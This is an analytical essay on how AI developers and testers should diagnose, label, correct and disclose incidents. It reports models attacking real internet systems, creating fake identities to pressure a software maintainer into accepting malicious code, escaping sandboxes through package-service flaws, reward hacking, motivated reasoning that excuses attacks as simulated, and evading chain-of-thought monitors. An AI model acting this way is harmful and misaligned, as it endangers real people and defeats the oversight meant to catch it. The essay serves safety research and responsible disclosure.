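The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission and did not check. This fits its reasoning, where it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether believing a target is real affects a model's behaviour in general, because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and another sign of this could change little. A model might also obey a prohibition whatever had led it to attack, so the result is better evidence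 of what stops the behaviour than of what causes it.

Another developer can still act on that by naming the permitted systems in the prompt and repeating the limits during long runs, in case its model loses track of them as Mythos 5 did.

### Examining internal activity

Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations, the patterns of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words, and a template lens measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. The investigators looked for places where these results conflicted with the model's own text.

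Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. However, autoencoder descriptions can include invented content, and some have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe a passage in which the model argues that it should continue. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own, and the results would not justify writing in an incident report that the model knew its targets were real.

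### Looking for a cause in training

If training rewards a behaviour, that behaviour should usually become more common over time, as serious unauthorised communication did in OpenAI's research model. Anthropic used a classifier to search Mythos 5's training for mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. It flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late.

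These figures are evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded the habit. But a small group of tasks could have rewarded it while the overall rate fell, and it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to what happened in the incident.

Training comparison versions can give stronger evidence, but it costs much more. The developer copies a partly trained model, continues training the copies in different ways, and gives them the same tests. Anthropic compared the finished Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same partly trained model but had more training on respecting limits. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left some of that training out of the finished model. It scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 over 60 test runs per version. The average was about 5.2 for the partly trained model, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the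 extra training.

The extra training probably reduces biased reasoning, although a single comparison cannot rule out ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison does not show where the behaviour came from, because the partly trained model already had it. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

### When the reporting body did not train the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to explain an incident without access to the models' training. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

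In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI knew the test design first-hand. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had no monitor built to watch the runs. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. AISI checked the other runs and found that the faulty prompt did not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI wrote that the evidence about what the agents believed was mixed and that it could not yet be certain.

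On 23 October, AISI (2026) returned to the question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. A technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describes the experiments in full. During a long task, a model writes summaries of its earlier work when the full record no longer fits in its memory. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

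With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. The team then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in three of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three cases concerning, but the drop from 25 supports AISI's August view that the lack of an explicit instruction contributed to the incident.

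The October report analyses the model's reasoning further than the August one does. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The team calls this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic had found something similar in a different incident.

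Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). This judgement is much harsher than Anthropic's July description of a different incident as an operational failure. The two organisations analysed the case separately but discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two teams with no contact.

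XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports continuing disagreement over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the scenario was an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models suspected this much more often. The team could not separate the two explanations.

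AISI also could not test its main hypothesis about training, that Mythos 5's training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish a task. Järviniemi and colleagues state that they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic had that information, and its measurements did not show biased reasoning increasing during training. A tester's report should therefore list the questions that only the developer can answer, and the developer should answer them publicly where it can.

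### Speed and certainty

Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was valuable, because if OpenAI had waited for its full report before issuing its first notice, Anthropic might have started looking a month later.

But it was possible to publish quickly without the July diagnosis. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents, and AISI published seven days after detecting its own. AISI left open what the agents had believed, so it later had no diagnosis to withdraw.

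The first report can give the facts, the steps taken to contain the incident, and the signs other developers should search for in their own records. It can also list possible causes, labeled as untested, and give a date for the next update. Companies can publish fixes before they finish analyzing the causes. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described security changes while the company's in-depth analysis was still under way.

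Some tests may be quick enough for the first report. Developers can show evidence to fresh copies of the model and ask follow-up questions using only the transcript and the existing model. If Anthropic had compared the 79% with the 1% in July, it would at least have had reason to hesitate. Training a comparison version takes much longer and should not delay disclosure.

### Labelling each cause

Anthropic's September assessment grades its claims with phrases such as "weakly suggest", "suspect" and "reasonably confident". These phrases are honest, but readers have to work out which ones express more confidence. Three fixed labels would be easier to use.

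- **Established:** records or repeated tests show that the condition contributed, and no serious rival explanation remains.
- **Supported:** the claim passed at least one test that it could have failed, but a rival explanation remains.
- **Conjectured:** the claim fits what happened, but nobody has tested it adequately.

The labels belong to individual claims, since one report may contain all three. For the incidents above, they might look like this:

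| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open internet connection made Anthropic's incidents possible | Established | The models could not otherwise have reached the outside systems |
| Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission | Supported | Signs that access was forbidden reduced the attacks, but might have done so whatever the cause |
| Biased reasoning contributed to Mythos 5's attacks | Supported | Several methods agree, but most rely on the model's own words or on simulations |
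| Training favoured conclusions that let Mythos 5 finish its tasks | Conjectured | AISI could not examine the training, and Anthropic's measurements give the idea little support |

Next to each label, the report should name the main rival explanation and a result that would change the label. Claims about what a model believed should rarely be labelled higher than "supported", because no current method can observe a belief directly. In July, Anthropic could have labelled the open connection as established, and the claim that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation as conjectured, so that other developers would know which part to rely on.

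### Correcting a published cause

Small factual errors need only a dated note that gives the old and new versions. Anthropic added one to its September assessment the day after publication. The assessment had said that PyPI removed the malicious package after about 90 minutes, but the removal took less than an hour. It had also said that the research model got into several neighbouring systems, but the model had entered only one. The July report had given the removal time more accurately, as roughly an hour, so a later report is not necessarily better on every point.

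A withdrawn diagnosis needs more than a note at the end, because readers may already have acted on it. People can also keep repeating the old explanation after it has been withdrawn. The Next Web's article on the September assessment described both biased reasoning and recklessness, but still explained the incidents by saying that the test environment had misled the model and "the model believed it".

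The company should put a notice at the top of the original report, keep the old text readable, and send the correction directly to everyone who received the first version. The notice should explain what evidence changed the diagnosis and whether the earlier fixes are still sufficient. For Anthropic's July report, the notice would tell developers who had only secured their networks that they also need to test how their models handle evidence and whether their monitors accept a model's excuses.

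## Describing a training cause without giving a capability recipe

Once investigators have tested a training cause, the company has to decide how precisely to describe it. It could name the kind of task that went wrong, print the task's scoring program, or publish everything it trained the model on. A more precise description gives other developers more to learn from, but it may also give a competitor a capability recipe or help someone build a dangerous model. This decision is easier to make for one detail at a time than for a whole report.

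### A procedure for each detail

1. Name the corrective action that the detail supports, such as searching old transcripts, repairing a scoring rule or adding a test. Leave out a detail that supports none.
2. Look for a coarser statement that supports the same action. A type of task can often replace an example, and a percentage can replace a count.
3. Work out what a rival or a malicious reader would gain from the finer statement, beyond what the coarser one and existing research already give them.
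4. Publish the coarsest version that still lets a reader check for the failure, predict it and prevent it. If only the finer version does this, weigh that benefit against the gain to rivals and malicious readers.

In the invoice example, other developers need to know that the scoring counted deliveries without recording which server carried them. They don't need the scoring program, because they have to inspect their own.

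The writer should also check what the details reveal when combined. Suppose a company reports that a fault affected 3 million training episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task), and later adds that this was 1.5% of the total. Readers can then calculate that the company ran 200 million episodes, which it may have wanted to keep secret. The percentage alone would have been enough for most readers.

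### One cause at four levels of detail

Some of Claude Mythos 5's training tasks required it to operate a computer through its screen, for example by filling in forms on a practice website. Some of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic found that the model then sometimes invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords or got around logins, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was simulated. It did so in about 0.025% of its RL episodes.

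The model was right that the websites were simulated, but in the PyPI incident it wrote the same thing about the real internet. Anthropic thinks training largely on simulations may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. Since the behaviour became less common during training, the link between training and the incident is still a conjecture, and a report should label it as one no matter how much detail it gives.

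| Level of detail | What a reader could check | What a reader could copy |
|---|---|---|
| "A training problem" | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| The type of flawed task and its measured frequency: computer-use tasks with no available solution, and reckless actions excused as simulated in about 0.025% of episodes | Whether its own computer-use tasks have solutions, and whether its transcripts contain the same excuse | Very little, since training on computer-use tasks is common practice |
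| The task's code: instructions, practice website and scoring program | Whether it uses the same task, and whether its own model misbehaves there | The task itself, which could teach computer use once repaired, or cheating if left as it is |
| The full training mix: every kind of task, with its share and order | Whether the flawed tasks had more effect in combination with other training | Much of the method for building a model as capable as Mythos 5 |

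The second level passes all three tests of transfer. A developer can look for unsolvable tasks, expect problems when a model encounters one in a setting it treats as a simulation, and fix the tasks or reward the model for stopping.

A developer can use the frequency to estimate how many transcripts to read. At a rate of 0.025%, a random sample needs about 12,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99975 ≈ 12,000). A developer who also knows the type of task can read far fewer. Anthropic measured a rate of about 0.65% early in training within the affected kinds of computer and website task, and at that rate about 460 episodes would be enough. Another developer's rate could be quite different, so these numbers are only a starting point.

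Anthropic also published a breakdown of the milder biased reasoning it found in training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model broke an instruction because the scoring would not check it. In 12.7% it found a loophole, and in 0.5% it argued that the situation wasn't real. Another developer could write a classifier for these excuses without seeing any of the tasks.

The task's code would matter more if several developers had bought the same task from one supplier, but even then the supplier's name and the task's identifier would probably be enough. The full training mix could help an investigator with questions like those AISI could not answer about Mythos 5. But very few developers could afford to repeat all of another company's training, so publishing the mix would prevent few failures.

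### The training that Mythos 5 did without

Anthropic's account of a decision about Mythos 5's training is a good example of the second level. Before releasing the model, Anthropic built a few early RL environments meant to teach the model to respect limits. One kind started with an ordinary task, made it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and gave a reward only if the model accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

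Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

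Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. It no longer believes the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and in its later comparison, the version with more of this training showed less biased reasoning.

Anthropic's description tells developers what kind of task to build, and they can apply it to tasks they already have. A coarser statement, such as "we should have done more alignment training", would not tell them this. The account also includes a warning to other companies not to assume that a small decline on alignment tests is harmless just because it falls within normal variation. Anthropic did not publish the tasks or their share of the training. Knowing the share would help a developer decide how much of this training to use, although the developer could find a suitable amount for its own model by experiment.

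The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and Anthropic did not say whether the version it used for comparison had the same penalty. A model trained to ask fewer questions might also be less likely to check whether it has permission, so the penalty could account for part of the difference in biased reasoning. One more sentence clarifying this would have shown other developers which of the two changes to examine first, while revealing almost nothing about how to build a capable model.

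### When reward code could see the model's reasoning

Many developers try not to score a model's chain of thought during training, because doing so may teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* that it had accidentally done this while training Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the reward code, the software that scores each attempt, access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes.

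The error occurred in office work, in operating a computer through its screen, and in a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

That is enough for other developers to check their own training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two methods, neither of which requires Anthropic's code. The first is to read 100 random examples of the exact input the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the sample has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). The second is to edit only the reasoning in a transcript, score it again, and see whether the reward changes.

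In August, Anthropic added that it had traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the system that runs its training environments. It did not describe them, but the second method would detect any misconfiguration that lets the reasoning affect the score, so most readers would learn little from a list. Other developers could also copy Anthropic's remedy of freezing changes to its production RL environments for about a month and requiring every environment to meet a common specification.

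OpenAI later found the same kind of error in its own training, after Redwood Research's article about Anthropic had praised it for seemingly avoiding the problem. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI had scanned earlier training runs with an automatic detector it built. For one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts. A random sample of 100 attempts would have had about a 78% chance of including at least one of these.

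The review does not say that Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to build the detector. The case therefore shows that two developers made the same mistake and that each could find it without knowing the details of the other's systems, but it is much weaker evidence that one learned from the other.

A trade secret can also matter to a report's conclusion, as OpenAI's account shows. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the affected graders' scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but pointed out that even a very weak influence on the scores could change a model after enough training. OpenAI had not revealed the commercially sensitive scale of its RL.

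To show why this matters, Redwood Research supposed that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens (pieces of text). If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them, and access to the reasoning changed at most 1% of its decisions, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. The true figure could be far lower, but outsiders cannot rule out a large one without knowing the scale.

OpenAI addressed part of this problem with a comparison. It deliberately scored the chain of thought in a set of experiments, and reported that all but one involved more affected samples than any of its released models had. Readers could then judge whether that amount of training was enough to change a model's reasoning, without learning how much training OpenAI does in total. Redwood Research found this compelling for the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had tested, but was less sure about rarer changes, such as a model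 learning not to mention a harmful goal.

Redwood Research suggested that OpenAI could also report the average difference between the scores of graders that can and cannot see the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of scores in training. This ratio would show how strongly the error influenced the reward without revealing anything about the scale of the training.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

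The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it and published two explanations within a few days. The difference between them is an early example of how much one more level of detail can add.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Other developers would know from this to be careful with feedback, but "short-term feedback" could mean ratings, how long people kept chatting, or whether they came back the next day. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this first explanation "relatively thin".

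OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) named the new reward signal, which Ezell and colleagues' summary of the case left out. OpenAI had started rewarding the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI also explained why its review had failed. Its release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Willison was delighted with the new account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

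Another developer could now check whether its own rewards include user ratings, train one version with them and one without, and test both for flattery. OpenAI did not publish the ratings or the weight it gave them. The weight would be hard to use elsewhere, because its effect depends on all the other rewards. A rival might still learn something from it about tuning a popular chatbot, so leaving it out was reasonable.

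OpenAI's account was weakest in its evidence. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version of the model without the user ratings. Reporting that comparison would have made the cause more certain without giving competitors much to copy.

### When the fault and the ability have the same source

The procedure is harder to apply when the technique behind a failure also made the model more capable. OpenAI's training in persistence and teamwork, for example, contributed to both useful skills and misconduct. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training while their scores on ordinary performance measures sometimes held steady or improved. A developer therefore cannot count on a drop in performance to reveal the problem. A company explaining such a failure may also have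 to mention a reward that its rivals would like to use.

A report can describe a visible symptom of the fault and leave out the technique. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. Another developer can search its own transcripts for similar notes without knowing how Anthropic's honesty reward works.

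Sometimes the fix also makes the model more capable. During its month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after repairing them. A repaired task rewards real work more accurately, so it probably makes the model better as well as safer. Anthropic could share its criteria for a sound task without releasing the software that finds flawed ones. A rival that adopted the criteria might become more competitive, but it would also have fewer tasks that teach its models to cheat.

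One disagreement over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about its architecture, the structure of the network. Fortune (2026) covered a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model passes information through some of the same layers several times before producing its next piece of text. This could let it do more of its thinking without writing it down. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) describes both the attraction, that the model becomes more capable, and the danger, that it becomes harder for people to follow.

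Astra's architecture is a design choice rather than an incident. But if a monitor missed an attack because the model had planned it without writing the plan down, the incident report would have to explain a technique that competitors want.

Outsiders have had trouble judging the technique from brief descriptions. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, had to guess what it was. He pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model could have the same effect. OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when instructed to. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more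 details later.

Redwood Research proposes that companies publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure for this, which estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. Publishing this measure would let outsiders compare models without seeing their designs.

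But a single figure may be too coarse. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who warned that a low figure could hide a "dial" that is easy to turn up. A company could publish both the model's current depth and the highest depth it could reach with minor changes. That would address the objection without explaining how to train the model, though rivals would still learn from a high figure and strong test results that the technique is worth trying. If other developers need more detail to prevent a repeat, a public report may be the wrong place for it.

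### Arguments for and against publishing training details

Companies have good reason to worry about misuse of the flawed tasks themselves. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' infrastructure. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack. Someone with a capable open-weight model and those 80 environments might be able to produce a similar model.

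That is a strong argument against publishing the environments, but not against describing them. The study gives their type and number, and its comparison of the model before and after the training is good evidence that reward hacking can cause this behaviour. A malicious reader could also get flawed tasks elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at AISI, partly reproduced an earlier Anthropic finding of this kind without using a company's production tasks, and published their code. Releasing Anthropic's tasks would therefore add less danger than it first seems, but it still wouldn't help other developers find faults in their own tasks.

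A report that helps competitors build more capable models sooner is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because it leaves everyone less time to solve the problems it describes. One fear raised in the discussion of Astra is that other companies will copy recurrent depth and take it further than OpenAI has. But competitors will keep training models either way, and without the report they may repeat the same faults. Whether sharing improves safety on balance depends on which details the report includes. Reporting that unsolvable tasks encourage cheating would probably improve a rival's safety more than its speed, while publishing the full training mix would probably help its speed more.

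Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the company that investigates an incident pays for the work and its competitors share the benefit. If publishing also revealed valuable methods to them, the company would have less reason to investigate deeply next time. Coarse descriptions reduce that risk, and they may be possible more often than companies first assume. Redwood Research initially struggled to evaluate OpenAI's account of the grading error because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions, so most of the missing information evidently had not needed to stay secret.

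Outsiders are also less likely to trust a company's conclusion if the company withholds information, such as a figure on which the conclusion depends. Redwood Research found OpenAI's account reasonable if readers gave the company the benefit of the doubt, but unconvincing if they assumed it had chosen its evidence selectively.

The best reason to disclose is that developers repeat each other's mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders, and neither had to reveal how it makes models capable to describe the error. But publishing a cause does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Anthropic had already found a smaller leak in the training of Opus 4.6, affecting less than 0.01% of samples, and still missed the larger one despite having every detail of its earlier mistake. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building environments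 and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this error. More technical detail would not have fixed that, so a report on such a case also needs to say that nobody was responsible for the check.

Disclosure also spreads safety knowledge beyond the few companies that can see frontier training. After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of it, with an impossible task, a vulnerable package service and notes from earlier agents. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic did not need OpenAI's training tasks to build the simulation. Researchers outside the companies can do similar work, as Golechha and colleagues did, but they only partly succeeded, which suggests that small experiments may miss effects that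 appear in real training.

A company that applies the procedure to its own secrets will tend to overestimate what a rival would gain and underestimate what other developers need. So it should have to name the specific gain before it withholds a detail that passes the tests of transfer. OpenAI could easily do this for the scale of its RL, because competitors would learn from the figure how much computing power it devotes to this stage of training. It is hard to name anything a rival would gain from the answer about Mythos 5's clarifying questions.

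## Timing the release of exploit details

Some details in an incident report are dangerous for only a limited time. A precise account of a software flaw can help attackers break into any system that still has it, but most of the danger passes once users install a fix. Software companies manage this period through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. This practice works well for the ordinary software flaws in AI incidents, but much less well for behaviors a model learned in training, because these may have no complete fix.

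### From private report to public advisory

The main international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates a security policy, even an unstated one. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives more practical advice, drawn from cases that CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated since 1988. Coordinated disclosure usually has five steps after someone discovers a flaw.

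1. Report: the finder privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the software. If the vendor doesn't reply, or several vendors have the same flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Confirmation: the vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. Fix: the vendor develops and tests a patch, or a workaround such as switching off a feature.
4. Advisory: the vendor publishes a notice of the flaw together with the fix.
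5. Deployment: users install the fix.

CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase. A fix protects nobody until someone installs it.

An embargo usually runs from the report of a flaw to the advisory, and during that time only those preparing the fix know about it. The embargo needs an end date, since a vendor under no pressure may leave the flaw unfixed. The best-known deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw against real users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

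These deadlines were still in force in November 2026, and vendors mostly met them. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 with a recorded fix time. The median fix time was 42 days, and three fixes took longer than 90. Another six flaws were unfixed past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### What an advisory contains

ISO's list of advisory elements includes an identifier, the date, the affected products, a description, the impact, the severity, the remedy and a revision history. The identifier is usually a CVE number, which refers to an entry in a public catalogue of flaws. According to Security Boulevard (2021), the standard advises leaving out anything that would give attackers an advantage. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw that has no fix, the vendor should still warn users and suggest temporary protection.

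Project Zero now publishes a little information much earlier. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It holds back technical details and proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of the attack) until the deadline for a fix has passed, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. This lets outsiders see whether a vendor is late without showing them how to attack its product.

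### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that let one program read another's memory, including passwords. They came from speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. Three competitors, Intel, AMD and Arm, all had to respond. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), CERT/CC's Manion told the US Senate that software updates could reduce the danger of some variants, but that fully resolving most of them would take newly designed hardware.

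The case resembles a training problem more than an ordinary software bug does. Rival companies had made similar design choices to improve performance, and the available fixes made their products slower.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, from researchers who included a member of Project Zero |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team |
| Late October | Some Linux kernel developers, at first through rumours |
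| End of November | Red Hat, a large Linux company |
| About 23 December | The BSD projects, which make free operating systems |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, the US government's response team, CERT/CC and some small cloud providers |

SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports that Google's response team lost 45 days because the chipmakers assumed Project Zero had already told the team about the flaws. The chipmakers shared little with each other. Cooperation improved after a meeting in early November, where a Google engineer explained one of Google's fixes to Microsoft and other companies. Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response* (2018) reports that one developer complained his colleagues had heard only rumours by 25 October.

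The companies had planned to disclose Meltdown and Spectre on 9 January 2018, but the flaws became public six days early. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes how the fixes revealed them. Outsiders noticed that changes that slowed Linux down were accepted without the usual resistance from its founder, and inferred that the changes addressed a serious problem.

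Many organisations then had to respond in a hurry. Some updates stopped computers from starting, and one for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributes such problems to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) found that none of the seven companies questioned by Congress had warned the US government's response team or CERT/CC. CERT/CC says such late notice can lead coordinators to publish wrong or inadequate advice.

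Intel (2018) defended the secrecy in a letter to Congress, arguing that telling more companies would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any sooner. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel that Edge describes, said that if the news had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix. Another panellist, the hardware designer Andrew Huang, replied that government hackers had probably learned of the flaws as early as the companies did.

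Manion's judgement seems the most balanced. He thought the process was reasonably successful but too secretive, and that cases involving many companies need wider notice and shorter embargoes. CERT/CC routinely tells more parties and has had only a few leaks in tens of thousands of cases. The 45-day gap at Google also shows that someone needs to keep a list of who has been told, because each company may assume that another has passed on the message.

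### OpenAI's report to JFrog

JFrog makes Artifactory, the package service through which OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes. In late June 2026, agents made themselves administrators by exploiting a flaw in how the service checked credentials. OpenAI reported this flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after its responders found the compromise. From 8 July, agents exploited a separate flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July.

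OpenAI mentioned a third-party package service in its public notice of 21 July but did not name the product, because JFrog was still working on a patch. JFrog announced the fix on 27 July in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), and OpenAI named the product as Artifactory the next day (Fortune, 2026). *Before the Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that catalogue entries published on 27 July gave the affected and fixed versions. Willison (2026) counted eight entries credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes.

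This sequence worked fairly well for other developers. From 21 July, they knew what kind of component had failed and could check their own. Attackers did not have the product's name, although the description narrowed their search.

JFrog had at most 21 days to fix the first flaw, and probably about a week to fix those OpenAI found after 19 July. JFrog wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but did not specify which event, and OpenAI described patching as still under way in its notice of 21 July. The date the fix reached customers is a safer guide for other companies.

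JFrog protected its cloud customers itself, but companies running their own copies had to install the update. OpenAI presented a detailed reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, when some of those companies may not have installed it yet. The full technical report came about four weeks after the fix, close to Project Zero's 30-day delay.

The report covers four kinds of flaw. An agent could trick the service into fetching addresses the sandbox could not reach, gain administrator rights with a forged credential, store its own file under a trusted name, or run code hidden in a software package. A developer with a different package service can test for all four without knowing how the agents exploited Artifactory.

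An embargo on a flaw is no reason to delay explaining the incident's other causes. When AI executives called for more detail in late July, as Fortune reported, JFrog had not yet released the fix, so OpenAI could not safely have described the flaw. But it could have said which monitors were off without putting JFrog's customers at risk.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company is responsible for the flaw. CERT/CC once handled a flaw that let an attacker alter an input so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) would misclassify it. The flaw affected all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Frontier developers, at least, are few enough for a coordinator to contact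 them all.

A learned behaviour may also have no patch, so an embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed might never end. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that some AI vendors' disclosure policies exclude model flaws because the results are hard to reproduce or because the vendor cannot fix them directly. More training can make a behaviour rarer without removing it, as Anthropic found with biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.

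Developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights, the numbers needed to run it. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. It warns that disclosure programmes now have to consider modified copies that nobody controls. A description of a weakness in such a model can help attackers as long as those copies are in use.

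Delaying publication does little good for weaknesses of this kind, so the writer has to choose a safe level of detail instead. Mythos 5's tendency to treat real systems as simulated is an example. Other developers need to know about it so they can test their own models, but an attacker could also use it by persuading a similar model that a real target is part of an exercise. The exact wording that works best would help attackers much more than developers, so the public report should never include it.

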